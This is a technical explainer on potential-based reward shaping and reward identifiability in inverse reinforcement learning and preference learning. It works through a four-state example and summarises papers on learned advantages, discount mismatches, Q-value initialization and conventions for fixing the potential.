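Many programs fit a function g whose sum over each fragment best explains people's answers, then use g as the reward. This assumes that people answer according to partial return, but they seem to follow something closer to regret. If they follow regret, g is the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines the consequences of using that advantage as a reward.

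If the program learns the advantages exactly, the mistake doesn't change the optimal policy. The program has learned the advantage form, which differs from the true reward only by shaping with Φ = V* (and, if transitions are random, by redistribution). Knox and colleagues call this reward "highly shaped" because an agent can act optimally by considering only its next reward. The discount factor then doesn't affect the optimal policy either.

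Errors in the learned advantages can change which action is best. Adding a constant to all the advantages doesn't change how well they fit comparisons of equal-length fragments, so such data can't ensure that the best action in each state has an advantage of 0. In the four-state example with the third action, suppose the program learns advantages that are all 5 too low, and the agent receives no reward after reaching D. Going left then returns −5 + 0.5 × (−5) = −7.5, while going straight to D returns −2 − 5 = −7. Going straight to D was the worst action, but it now has the highest return because it ends the task sooner. If the constant also applied to every step spent in D, it wouldn't change which action is best.

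Errors in the other direction can make an agent avoid finishing. If some loop has a positive total reward and there is no discounting, the agent does best by repeating it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the task even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. They compared agents that treated the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest learned advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better.

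One remedy is to include fragments that continue past the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each step after it. This gives the program a fixed point of comparison, and in the experiments it moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to 0. Subtracting the highest learned value in each state would make it exactly 0, but this is safe only if people follow regret. If they followed partial return and the program had learned the original rewards, the subtraction would leave −1 for the step from A to B and 0 for every other step, so the agent would go right.

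Another way to avoid the problem is not to learn a reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It replaces the advantages in the regret model with the policy's log probabilities, because a soft-optimal policy's log probabilities are proportional to its entropy-regularised advantages. The probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so the method cannot add an arbitrary constant to that state's log probabilities. With unlimited data from people whose preferences follow the regret model, it recovers the optimal policy without choosing a potential.

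### Training people to follow a model

Researchers can also try to get people to answer as the preference model predicts, rather than change the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of intervention on the delivery task. All participants learned the same rewards, so any change in their answers came from how they used those rewards.

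In the first experiment, participants saw either the partial return or the regret of each fragment next to the recording. Each group had about 40 people, and its preferences shifted towards the model whose numbers it saw. The second experiment taught participants, ten per group, to calculate one of the two quantities themselves, and this also shifted preferences towards the corresponding model in both groups. When other participants learned one of the calculations on the delivery task and then judged a different game, only the partial-return training had a measurable effect on which model fitted their answers. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in a new setting was too tiring. The untrained group's answers were also already close to the regret model, which left less room for regret training to improve the fit.

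The third experiment changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but this shift was not statistically significant. The wording of a question can therefore affect how much we can learn about the potential from a set of comparisons.

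People trained to use partial return gave answers that matched it well, but the rewards learned from those answers performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor performance to what partial-return comparisons cannot identify.

They also studied a third model, in which people judge the change in expected return over a fragment, G(σ) + γⁿV*(sₙ) − V*(s₀) with discounting. Without randomness, this equals minus the regret, so the 2022 delivery experiment could not distinguish the two models. With randomness, it also includes luck. Suppose the agent in the four-state example slips to B on one in ten attempts to go right. A person who follows regret prefers the slip to a deliberate move to B with probability 0.31, whether the slip's reward is 1 or 10, as long as the average reward for going right stays at 1. A person who follows the change in expected return prefers the slip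 with probability 0.73 when its reward is 1 and almost 1 when its reward is 10. Shaping changes none of these probabilities, so preferences under this model can reveal a redistribution of reward across next states but still not the potential.

In a version of the delivery task with tunnels that led to random places, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked ten people which path they would prefer to start with. They meant the question to encourage judgements based on the change in expected return, but the only significant shift was towards regret. They suggest that future work deliberately collect different kinds of answers. Partial-return comparisons can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret comparisons can show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

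## When does the choice of potential change what an agent does?

In the shifted form, an agent receives a penalty of 4 when it enters C and a bonus of 8 one step later, which is worth 4 after discounting. The two cancel only if the agent leaves C before the run ends, discounts the bonus by the factor used to calculate the penalty, and receives each amount for the step it actually takes. Each of these conditions can fail in practice, and the choice of potential then affects behaviour. It can also affect behaviour early in learning, when the agent may have seen the penalty but not yet the bonus.

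### Runs that stop early

Suppose every run in the four-state example stops after one step. Under the original rewards, left earns 0 and right earns 1, so the agent should go right. Under the shifted rewards, left earns 0 and right earns −3, so it should go left. The shift lowers the reward for entering C by 4, and the run ends before a later step can make up for it.

The difference comes from γᵀΦ(s_T), the term that the telescoping sum leaves when a run stops after T steps. In the one-step run, this term is 0 for left and 0.5 × (−8) = −4 for right. Its weight γᵀ shrinks as runs get longer, but slowly when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, the weight is still 0.13 after 200 steps.

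*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates the problem using an agent that can end a run in either of two goals. The first goal has reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the second has reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, entering the first is worth 1,000γ and entering the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with zero reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Ng and colleagues had left shaping rewards undefined for steps out of a goal because the agent never takes such steps. Grześ points out that the step into a goal matters more, because its shaping reward includes the goal's potential.

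The remedy is to set the potential of the last state in every run to zero. The shaping reward on the last step then subtracts the potential the agent has built up. Setting that shaping reward to zero instead, as Grześ had earlier proposed, does not work. In the four-state example, let Φ(C) = 8 and every other potential be zero. The agent gains 4 for entering C and should lose 8 for leaving it. If the program omits shaping on the last step, the agent keeps the 4, and going right returns 5 while going left returns 2.

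The rule also covers runs that a program cuts off after a fixed number of steps. A state needs a potential of zero only in runs that stop there, and can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. In the one-step version of the shifted form, the program would set Φ(C) to zero, making the reward for going right 1 again.

This preserves the best policy for the shortened runs, which may not be the policy the designer wants. If the designer shortened the runs to save time but cares about the full task, the agent should go left. The advantage form, with its potentials left in place, gives 0 for left and −1 for right even after one step. It is correct for the full task because the potential of the last state stands in for the rewards the agent would have collected later. Some planning programs look only a limited number of steps ahead and use a non-zero final potential for this purpose.

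With several agents, a final potential can also create a new equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Grześ gives an example of a two-step game in which two agents can reach outcomes worth 10, 9 or −10. No equilibrium leads to −10, because the first agent could switch to the path worth 9. If the game ends at the state worth −10, a large enough potential on that state makes going there an equilibrium.

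A final potential of zero is sufficient but not necessary to keep the best policies unchanged. Forbes and Roberts (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation (Student Abstract)*, prove that the best policies also stay the same if, at every step, the agent's current action cannot affect the expected value of the discounted final potential minus the current potential. They use this condition to add exploration bonuses without changing the best policies. They give the agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, then subtract the whole discounted sum of the bonuses on the last step.

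Forbes and Roberts tested the method on a small grid with a locked door. With the largest bonus, trained agents needed about 51 steps per run with repayment and 62 without it. Repayment worked there only after the researchers also subtracted the average past bonus from each new one. Without that subtraction, agents with repayment took about 635 steps, no better than agents with no bonus. Both versions have the same best policies, so the difference came entirely from learning.

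All these remedies require knowing the potential. A designer who added the shaping knows it, but an observer who inferred the four shifted rewards from behaviour cannot tell how much of the −3 for entering C is a deposit. Using those rewards with shorter runs is therefore unsafe, even if they perfectly explain the agent's behaviour in full-length runs.

### A different discount factor

Now suppose the runs finish, but an agent trains on the shifted rewards with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5. Going right returns −3 + 0.9 × 8 = 4.2 and going left returns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the agent goes right. Under the original rewards, going left would still be better, returning 3.6 compared with 1 for going right.

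To see where the error comes from, let γ be the factor used to build the shaping term and γ' the one the agent uses. Then

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ')Φ(s').

The part in brackets is ordinary shaping for the new discount factor, so it changes no choices. The remainder, (γ − γ')Φ(s'), is an extra reward for arriving in s'. For C it is (0.5 − 0.9) × (−8) = 3.2, which raises the return from going right from 1 to 4.2. The agent pays a deposit of 4 but now values the refund of 8 at 7.2.

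| Agent's discount factor | Original: left, right | Advantage form: left, right | Shifted form: left, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4, 1 | 0, −1 | 0.4, −2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2, 1 | 0, −1 | 2, 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.6, 1 | 0, −1 | 3.6, 4.2 |

An impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.1 should go right, because the reward of 4 comes too late to be worth waiting for. Under either shaped reward, it goes left. With the advantage form, an agent can choose by considering only its next reward, and it goes left at every discount factor. This form reproduces the old choice but contains no information about how a more or less patient agent should choose.

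A designer can make the same mistake by leaving γ out of the formula and using Φ(s') − Φ(s) as the bonus. This is shaping for a discount factor of 1, and it gives the agent an extra reward of (1 − γ')Φ(s') each time it enters s'.

If we know that no potential exceeds M in absolute value, the extra rewards can change a return by at most |γ − γ'|M/(1 − γ'). A small error in the discount factor is then harmless as long as the potentials are small and the differences in return between policies are not too small. But behaviour puts no limit on the size of the potential. With Φ(C) = −200, the reward is −99 for entering C and 200 for leaving it, and left still beats right by 1 at a discount factor of 0.5. At 0.51, right beats left, with a return of 3 against 2.04.

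*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a general version of this result. It applies to any agent whose policy does not change under shaping with its own discount factor, which includes optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents. Even complete knowledge of such an agent's policy does not guarantee a reward with the correct optimal policy at another discount factor, however close the two factors are. Some rewards consistent with the agent's policy will rank policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order. The only exception is an environment where the agent's actions never affect the next state, because the agent then never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

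A related problem arises when the observer is wrong about the discount factor of the person they are watching. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the error in an inferred reward on a scale where 0 means it ranks all policies correctly and 1 means it ranks them in reverse. Two unrelated rewards are usually about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slightly wrong discount factor rules out any guaranteed error bound below 0.5.

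In the four-state example, suppose a person discounts by 0.5 and the observer assumes 0.9. The person behaves the same way under the original and the shifted rewards, so the observer infers the same reward in both cases. But at 0.9, left is better under the original rewards and right is better under the shifted ones, so the inferred reward must rank the two actions wrongly in one of the two cases.

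Judging the result by the person's own discount factor doesn't help. The observer could explain the behaviour with a reward of 1 for the step from A to B and nothing else. Shaping that reward with Φ(C) = 10 and a discount factor of 0.9 adds 9 for entering C and −10 for leaving it, and the new reward explains the behaviour equally well. But at a discount factor of 0.5, left is better under the first reward, by 1 to 0, and right is better under the second, by 4 to 1.

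These theorems describe the worst case. Skalse and Abate note that a narrower set of candidate rewards might avoid it if the true reward is known to be in that set. They also note that published estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so an observer is unlikely to have exactly the right value. Many behavioural studies find that people do not discount by a constant factor. It is an open question whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting, the usual alternative.

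### Rewards attached to actions

A shaped reward stored by action instead of by transition can fail when transition probabilities change, as the wet-floor example showed. The stored reward still includes a term for the potential of the state where the action used to lead.

We can construct a more extreme case by swapping the outcomes of the two actions at A, so that left leads to C and right leads to B. The rewards for moving between states stay the same, so the return is now 2 for going right and 1 for going left.

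Suppose a program has stored the advantage form by action, with 0 for left, −1 for right, and 0 for the single actions at B and C. An agent that uses this table after the swap still goes left and earns a true return of 1 instead of 2. If the program has instead stored the same rewards by transition, with 0 for moving from A to B and −1 for moving from A to C, the agent goes right and earns 2.

The stored value for left is 0, the sum of an immediate reward of 0, a discounted potential of 0.5 × 4 for reaching B, and −2 for leaving A. After the swap, left no longer leads to B, but its stored value still includes B's discounted potential.

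*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) instead recommends rewards that depend only on the state when they have to work under new dynamics. It proves that if the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, and the learned reward produces the best policy in one suitably connected environment, then it will do so under any dynamics. The paper also states a converse, that any reward with this property must depend only on the state, but this is too strong. Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a state-only reward makes it depend on the next state as well, yet the best policy stays the same under any dynamics, by the argument that Jenner and colleagues give.

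Even when rewards are stored by transition, next-state redistribution can still make an inferred reward fail in a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that redistribution also defeats an observer with slightly wrong transition probabilities, in the same way that shaping defeats one with a slightly wrong discount factor.

### Shaping as a change in starting estimates

Even if the runs finish, the discount factor is right and the rewards belong to transitions, an agent still has to learn the best policy. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for each action in each state. After a step from s to s' with reward r, it updates

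Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)],

where the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each experience moves the estimate.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that shaping has the same effect on this method as adding the potential Φ to the starting estimates. If one learner receives shaped rewards and starts from estimates Q₀(s,a), and another receives the original rewards and starts from Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s), their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s), provided both go through the same sequence of steps.

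The proof is by induction. The claim is true at the start. Suppose that it is true before some step, so that the second learner's estimates are Q(s,a) + Φ(s). The term in brackets for the second learner is

r + γ max [Q(s',a') + Φ(s')] − Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

Φ(s') is the same for every action a', so it comes out of the maximum, and the expression becomes

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a).

This equals the first learner's term, computed with its shaped reward, so both learners change their estimates by the same amount and the gap is still Φ(s).

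The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by the differences between estimates in a state, because adding Φ(s) to every estimate leaves those differences unchanged. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based. They include the greedy rule, which always takes the action with the highest estimate; ε-greedy, which chooses at random a small fraction ε of the time and is otherwise greedy; and Boltzmann exploration, which applies the soft-optimal agent's rule to the current estimates. The result also holds for related methods such as Sarsa, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next.

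The equivalence explains how shaping can change what an agent does without changing what it should do. Suppose that a greedy agent starts with all estimates at zero, uses a learning rate of α = 0.1 and tries right first. Under the original rewards, its estimate for right rises to 0.1. The estimate for left is still 0, so the agent goes right on every later run and never discovers the reward of 4. Under the shifted rewards, the estimate for right falls to −0.3. The agent tries left next, learns about the reward at B, and keeps going left.

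An unshaped agent would also have gone left if it had started with an estimate of −8 for C. That estimate is wrong, since C is worth 0, but it discourages the agent from going the wrong way. Another potential could instead discourage it from going the right way. Exploration eventually corrects such errors, but this can take a long time. Wiewiora cites earlier results that an agent looking for a goal may need a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem if its starting estimates are too low. In a deterministic environment, high starting estimates reduce this to a polynomial number.

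Bahrpeyma warns that the equivalence may not hold for every learner. It can fail for rules that use the absolute size of estimates and for neural networks, where updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

### Adding the same number to every potential

Adding the same constant to every potential is the simplest test of whether potentials matter in practice. It preserves the designer's ranking of the states. Müller and Kudenko study such shifts in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

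When an agent first tries an action, and every estimate still equals some starting value Q₀, the update moves that action's estimate towards R' + γQ₀, where R' is the shaped reward. The estimate rises if R' is more than (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if it is less. A good potential should raise the estimate after a step towards the goal and lower it after a step away, so its usefulness also depends on the starting estimates and the ordinary rewards.

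The constant can correct a mismatch between the rewards and the starting estimates, Q₀. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state raises the reward for each step between such states by b. If an ordinary step has reward r, choosing b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r cancels the effect of both r and the starting estimates on those steps.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid where the potential came from the exact distance to the goal, with γ = 0.95 and starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, the agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps if b had the recommended value. Performance did not improve with the other values tested, even though every version had the same best policy and an essentially perfect guide to the goal.

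When each step had a reward of −1 instead, the correct shift again helped, but some runs failed completely. The potential of a terminal state has to stay at zero to protect the best policy, and this rule made learning harder here. With starting estimates of zero, b is 1 and the shift lowers every potential except those of terminal states by 20, which adds 20 to the reward for ending a run anywhere. The program also ended runs after 250 steps, and some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier run had been cut off.

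They also trained neural networks on two standard control tasks. In Cart Pole, an agent keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart and receives a reward of 1 for each step, so the formula suggests a negative b. Agents with b at or below zero learned faster than those without shaping, while agents with a positive b scored close to zero. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, and the agent receives −1 for each step. Only agents with b = 0 or b = 1 solved the task reliably, and those with b = 1, which offsets the step reward, did best.

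Adding a constant to a continuous potential cannot make the shaping reward positive for every improvement and negative for every decline. If Φ(s) = 1 and γ = 0.99, a small improvement to 1.005 is penalised, because the shaping reward is 0.99 × 1.005 − 1, or about −0.005. When the potential is negative, small declines are rewarded. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially, so that each improvement is large relative to the current level.

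A learner may also avoid finishing if the potential is higher than the reward for the goal, because the last step then has a negative shaped reward. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* therefore limits its learned potential to 0.9 when the goal is worth 1, so the shaped reward for the final step is always at least 0.1.

### Potentials that change during training

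When a program revises the potential, estimates that were correct under the old potential become wrong under the new one, and this can temporarily lead the agent to choose a worse action. Suppose an agent has learned the shifted rewards perfectly, with estimates of 2 for left, 1 for right and 8 for C, and the program then switches to the original rewards, which also favour left. If the agent has α = 0.5 and tries right once, it receives 1 while its estimate for C is still 8. Its estimate for right therefore moves halfway from 1 to 5, reaching 3, and the agent goes right in the next three runs too, until its estimate for C has fallen far enough.

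Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a single adjustment to the starting estimates cannot reproduce a potential that keeps changing. Bahrpeyma's framework distinguishes three timescales: the agent's individual steps, the program's revisions of the potential, and the periods between revisions when the potential stays fixed. The distinction matters for replay because the arrival and departure potentials can come from different revisions.

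The framework also sorts methods by the strength of their guarantees. Some preserve the best policy exactly throughout training. Others recover it only in the limit, as the influence of the added reward fades. A third group has weaker guarantees, such as that the policy eventually comes within a chosen distance of the best. Many methods have no formal guarantee and rely on checking performance on the original task. These categories apply to rewards added to a task's own reward. If a learned reward replaces the task reward, the theorem does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same unless someone proves how the two rewards are related.

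Bahrpeyma separates whether shaping is safe from whether it helps, and finds much less theory on the second question. One line of work counts the decisions between an action and the next informative reward, and proves that learning can be much faster when this number is small. Gupta and colleagues proved in 2022 that particular shaped rewards reduce the experience one exploration method needs. Neither result covers the combination of neural networks, stored experience and changing potentials that many current programs use.

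## Can the potential be fixed by convention, by assumption or by more data?

Observers who know only an agent's choices often need to report a single reward function, so they must choose a potential. They can adopt a convention for picking one reward function from each set related by shaping, which implies nothing about the agent. They can make an assumption about the true reward, which may be false. Or they can collect evidence that rules out some potentials.

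Conventions, assumptions and measurements are easy to confuse because the same equation can express any of them. Suppose an observer writes that the reward for the step from C to D is 0. This could be a choice of zero point, like setting the ground of a circuit to 0 volts. It could also be an assumption about the agent or the result of a measurement. The difference matters when someone uses the reward to predict what the agent will do in new circumstances.

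### Conventions that pick one reward

One convention is to represent each reward function by its advantage form, which is the same for all reward functions related by shaping. For a soft-optimal agent, the corresponding convention is to use the reward (1/β) log π(a|s), which an observer can compute from the agent's choice probabilities.

Jenner and colleagues propose a convention that requires neither a policy nor the transition probabilities. It uses the divergence of a reward function, which at each state is the total reward on the arrows leaving the state minus the discounted total on the arrows entering it:

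(div R)(s) = Σ R(arrows out of s) − γ Σ R(arrows into s).

They choose this formula so that divergence and gradient are related as in ordinary vector calculus. If we multiply each reward by the gradient of Φ on the same arrow and add up the products, we get

Σ R × grad Φ = −Σ Φ(s) × (div R)(s),

where the first sum runs over arrows and the second over states.

A reward function is divergence-free if its divergence is zero at every state. Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward function on a finite graph splits in exactly one way into a divergence-free reward function and a gradient. Shaping changes only the gradient, so each set of reward functions related by shaping contains exactly one that is divergence-free. Jenner and colleagues compare choosing that one to gauge fixing in physics.

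The divergence-free reward function is also the smallest in its set, if we measure size by adding up the squares of the rewards. Call it R₀. Any other reward function in the set is R₀ + grad Φ for some Φ, and its squared size is

Σ R₀² + 2 Σ R₀ × grad Φ + Σ (grad Φ)².

The middle term equals −2 Σ Φ(s) × (div R₀)(s), which is zero. The sum of squares of every other reward function in the set is therefore larger by Σ (grad Φ)².

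In the four-state example, zero divergence at B and C means that the reward for B→D is half the reward for A→B, and the reward for C→D is half the reward for A→C. No arrows enter A, so its two outgoing rewards add up to zero. If the reward for A→B is x, the curl is x + 0.25x + x + 0.25x = 2.5x. The curl has to be 1, so x = 0.4, and the four rewards are 0.4 for A→B, −0.4 for A→C, 0.2 for B→D and −0.2 for C→D. Shaping the original rewards with Φ(A) = 1.5, Φ(B) = 3.8, Φ(C) = 0.2 and Φ(D) = 0 produces these values. The sum of their squares is 0.4, compared with 17 for the original rewards, 1 for the advantage form and 89 for the shifted form.

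This choice still depends on the weight that the general definition gives each transition. The formula above sets every weight to 1. If the steps into D count a quarter as much as the steps out of A, the smallest rewards are 0.25, −0.25, 0.5 and −0.5. The largest reward is then for B→D instead of A→B, although the agent has not changed. Jenner and colleagues consider equal weights fairly natural for a finite graph. For continuous states, however, "equal" depends on the coordinates we use to describe the states, so we have to choose the weights explicitly.

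*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "gauge-fixed space" for a much smaller convention. The paper studies very large populations in which each agent responds to the behaviour of the whole. Its method fits two sets of auxiliary numbers, each with one number per state. Adding a constant to every number in a set makes no difference, so the method requires each set to sum to zero. This removes two free constants, one per set, and leaves the recovered policy unchanged. It does not remove the freedom to choose a separate potential value for every state.

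### Making a learned reward readable

A convention can also make a learned reward easier for people to understand. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, want people to be able to check the reward for mistakes before anyone relies on it. Shaping can make a simple reward look complicated, so they search for the potential that makes it look as simple as possible and plot the result.

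Jenner and Gleave measure simplicity in two ways. The sparsity measure is the average size of the rewards, computed from either |R| or log(1 + |R|), and minimising it favours rewards that are mostly zero. The smoothness measure applies the same functions to the difference between one reward and the next, so minimising it favours rewards that change gradually over time. Gradient descent adjusts the potential to reduce one of these measures. This only requires evaluating the learned reward, so the method works however the reward was learned. Neither measure captures everything that makes a reward readable, so they suggest showing people several versions.

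The first tests used two ten-by-ten grids. In one, the only reward was 1 at a goal square, and in the other, the rewards favoured a diagonal path to the goal. Jenner and Gleave added shaping to both rewards, using potentials based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. In each case the method recovered a reward close to the original.

Learned rewards were harder to simplify. On the same grids, Jenner and Gleave trained reward models from simulated preferences and from demonstrations. The models trained on preferences still looked very noisy after preprocessing, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. Those trained on demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. No potential could remove these differences, which suggests that the models had not learned a shaped version of the true reward.

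They found the same pattern in Mountain Car, where they plotted the reward over time as an expert drove. One model learned from preferences based on the true reward, and another from preferences based on the true reward shaped by the optimal values, to imitate people who reward progress. Preprocessing made both easier to read, especially the second, but some noise remained. When they applied the method directly to shaped versions of the true reward, it returned simple curves without noise, so the noise left in the learned models was probably a real error. This is a useful way to apply a convention, because an error that remains under every choice of potential cannot be an artefact of the potential.

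However, the simplest reward is not always unique. In the four-state example, a single non-zero reward can produce a curl of 1 in four ways: 1 for A→B, −1 for A→C, 2 for B→D, or −2 for C→D. The original reward function has two non-zero rewards, so it is not among the sparsest. If we minimise the total absolute size instead, the first two solutions tie at 1, as does any mixture of them, such as 0.5 for A→B and −0.5 for A→C. Depending on where the program started its search, one reader might conclude that the agent likes going to B, and another that it dislikes going to C.

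Shaping affects learning, so Jenner and Gleave also warn that an agent trained on the learned reward may not behave as people would expect from the readable version.

### Knowing the reward of one action

Econometricians usually settle the potential by assuming they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In the bus-engine model, the anchor action is replacing the engine, at a cost specified in advance. Kang shows how the anchor rewards determine every other reward r(s,a) for a soft-optimal agent, if we know the transition probabilities, γ and β. With β = 1 and an anchor reward of zero, the argument has three steps.

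1. The log ratios of the choice probabilities give the differences between Q-values in each state.
2. For the anchor action a*, we have V(s) = γE[V(s')] − log π(a*|s), where the average is over the next states that a* leads to. Since γ is below 1, this equation has exactly one bounded solution for V.
3. The Q-value of the anchor is V(s) + log π(a*|s). The differences from the first step then give the other Q-values, and the Bellman equation gives the rewards.

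In the four-state example, we can choose the action right as the anchor at A and set its reward to 0. B and C have only one action each, which has to be the anchor, so the rewards for B→D and C→D are also 0. V(B) and V(C) are then 0, and V(A) = −log 0.27 = 1.31. The Q-value of right is 0 and that of left is 1, so the reward for left must be 1. If we instead use the correct rewards of 1 for right, 4 for B→D and 0 for C→D, the same calculation gives the correct reward of 0 for left, but we have to supply three rewards to recover one.

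Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because the model can still represent any preferences between actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, call it "far from innocuous". They note that a model with the wrong anchor can fit the observed choices perfectly and still make false predictions about a changed environment. These views are compatible, since an anchor is a harmless convention for describing observed behaviour but becomes an assumption when we use the rewards to predict behaviour elsewhere. We cannot test that assumption on the original data, because the anchor restricts no choice probabilities.

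Researchers often recover a reward in order to make predictions. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market that economists used to predict the effects of lower taxes on new cars. Those taxes had hardly changed before, so past responses to tax changes were little help.

Some anchors are more believable than others. Rawat and Rust discuss a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read serial fiction one episode at a time. The study assumes that stopping, which readers can always do, has a reward of zero and leads to a state where nothing further happens. With this assumption, Lee and colleagues could separate the immediate reward of reading an episode from the expected value of continuing the story. The assumption is believable because a reader who leaves for good plausibly gets nothing more from the story.

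*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* generalises the anchor. Instead of the reward of one action, it fixes the average reward in each state:

Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

Here μ gives each action a weight, and g is any bounded function we choose. An anchor action is the special case in which μ puts all the weight on one action. If μ weights all actions equally and g is zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero, which gives 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0 in the example. The paper proves that any such rule picks exactly one reward function. To find it, a program estimates the choice probabilities π. It then computes the Q-values of the policy μ for the reward log π(a|s) − g(s), subtracts their μ-weighted average in each state and adds g(s).

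The same rule can also use outcome data. Suppose hospital records show the average outcome for patients in each condition, but not which treatment each patient received. If the outcomes measure the reward and the doctors being studied chose the treatments, we can set μ to the doctors' observed policy and g to the recorded averages. In the four-state example, the averages would be 0.27 at A, 4 at B and 0 at C. Together with the choice probabilities, these determine all four original rewards. The paper reports a test with 20 actions in which adding separate outcome data recovered the reward more accurately than anchor methods that used behaviour alone.

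Comparing policies in the original environment with the original discount factor doesn't require this normalization. According to the paper, the convenient choice log π(a|s) is enough there, because shaping preserves the margins between policies. The normalization matters when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, or when interpreting individual rewards.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

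Another common assumption is that the reward depends on the agent's current state and not on its action. In the four-state example, left and right then have the same immediate reward, R(A), which is the reward for leaving A. Left can therefore be better by 1 only if 0.5 × [R(B) − R(C)] = 1, where R(B) and R(C) are the rewards for leaving B and C. This gives R(B) − R(C) = 2 and determines nothing else.

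The assumption is false here, because the original rewards for the two steps out of A are 0 and 1. But rewards of 0 for both steps out of A, 2 for B→D and 0 for C→D fit the agent's choices perfectly, so the observer can't tell from those choices that the assumption is false.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, builds this assumption into a neural network. A classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from those of an agent in training, while the agent learns to make its steps look like the demonstrator's. The classifier scores each step by

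f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

and treats the step as the demonstrator's with probability exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)), where π is the agent's policy. The designers intend g to be the reward and h to absorb the shaping.

If training succeeds completely, the classifier can do no better than guessing, so its probability is one half and f = log π(a|s), which is the soft advantage when β = 1. As Kang points out, the network has then learned only the choice probabilities, and only the restriction on g separates reward from potential. If g could also depend on the action, we could choose any h and adjust g to compensate.

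Requiring the reward to depend only on the state identifies it up to a constant only if the environment has enough connections. When transitions are deterministic, shaping a state-only reward produces another state-only reward only if, for each state s, the potential is the same at every state the agent can reach from s in one step. We call two states linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. If these links connect all the states, the potential must be constant. The four-state example fails this condition. B and C are linked because the agent can reach both from A, but neither is linked to D, and no step leads to A. We can therefore still change Φ(A) freely, and change Φ(B) and Φ(C) by the same amount.

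Random transitions make identification harder. Suppose one action always leads to X, and another leads to Y or Z with equal probability. A potential of 0 at X, 1 at Y and −1 at Z has the same average for both actions, so the agent's choice between them cannot reveal the potential. Kang notes that a 2024 variant of the method replaces h(s') with its average over next states. This makes the score fit the Bellman equation but does not remove the ambiguity.

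Assuming that the reward depends only on the state can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. With the reward from their method, the robot learned a new crawling gait. An earlier adversarial method, which did not separate the reward from the potential, failed completely. But Rawat and Rust consider state-only rewards unrealistic for most economic problems, where costs and benefits usually depend on what people do.

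### Simplicity and prior beliefs

Simplicity can serve as an assumption as well as make a reward easier to read. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that can change over time in tasks with a fixed number of steps. The ambiguity is even larger in this setting because the potential can differ at each time step. To reduce this ambiguity, they look for rewards that change as rarely as possible.

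Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval for as long as one fixed reward function can explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of reward changes in polynomial time. Behaviour can contradict the assumption that rewards never change, but it cannot contradict an anchor. Even with the fewest changes, several reward functions may explain the same interval, and the algorithm picks any of them.

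They also consider rewards built from a small number of unknown features, with weights that vary over time. If we give each time step's rewards a column in a table, the number of features needed is the rank of the table. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so they use a convex approximation. Both methods depend on the true reward being simple in the chosen sense.

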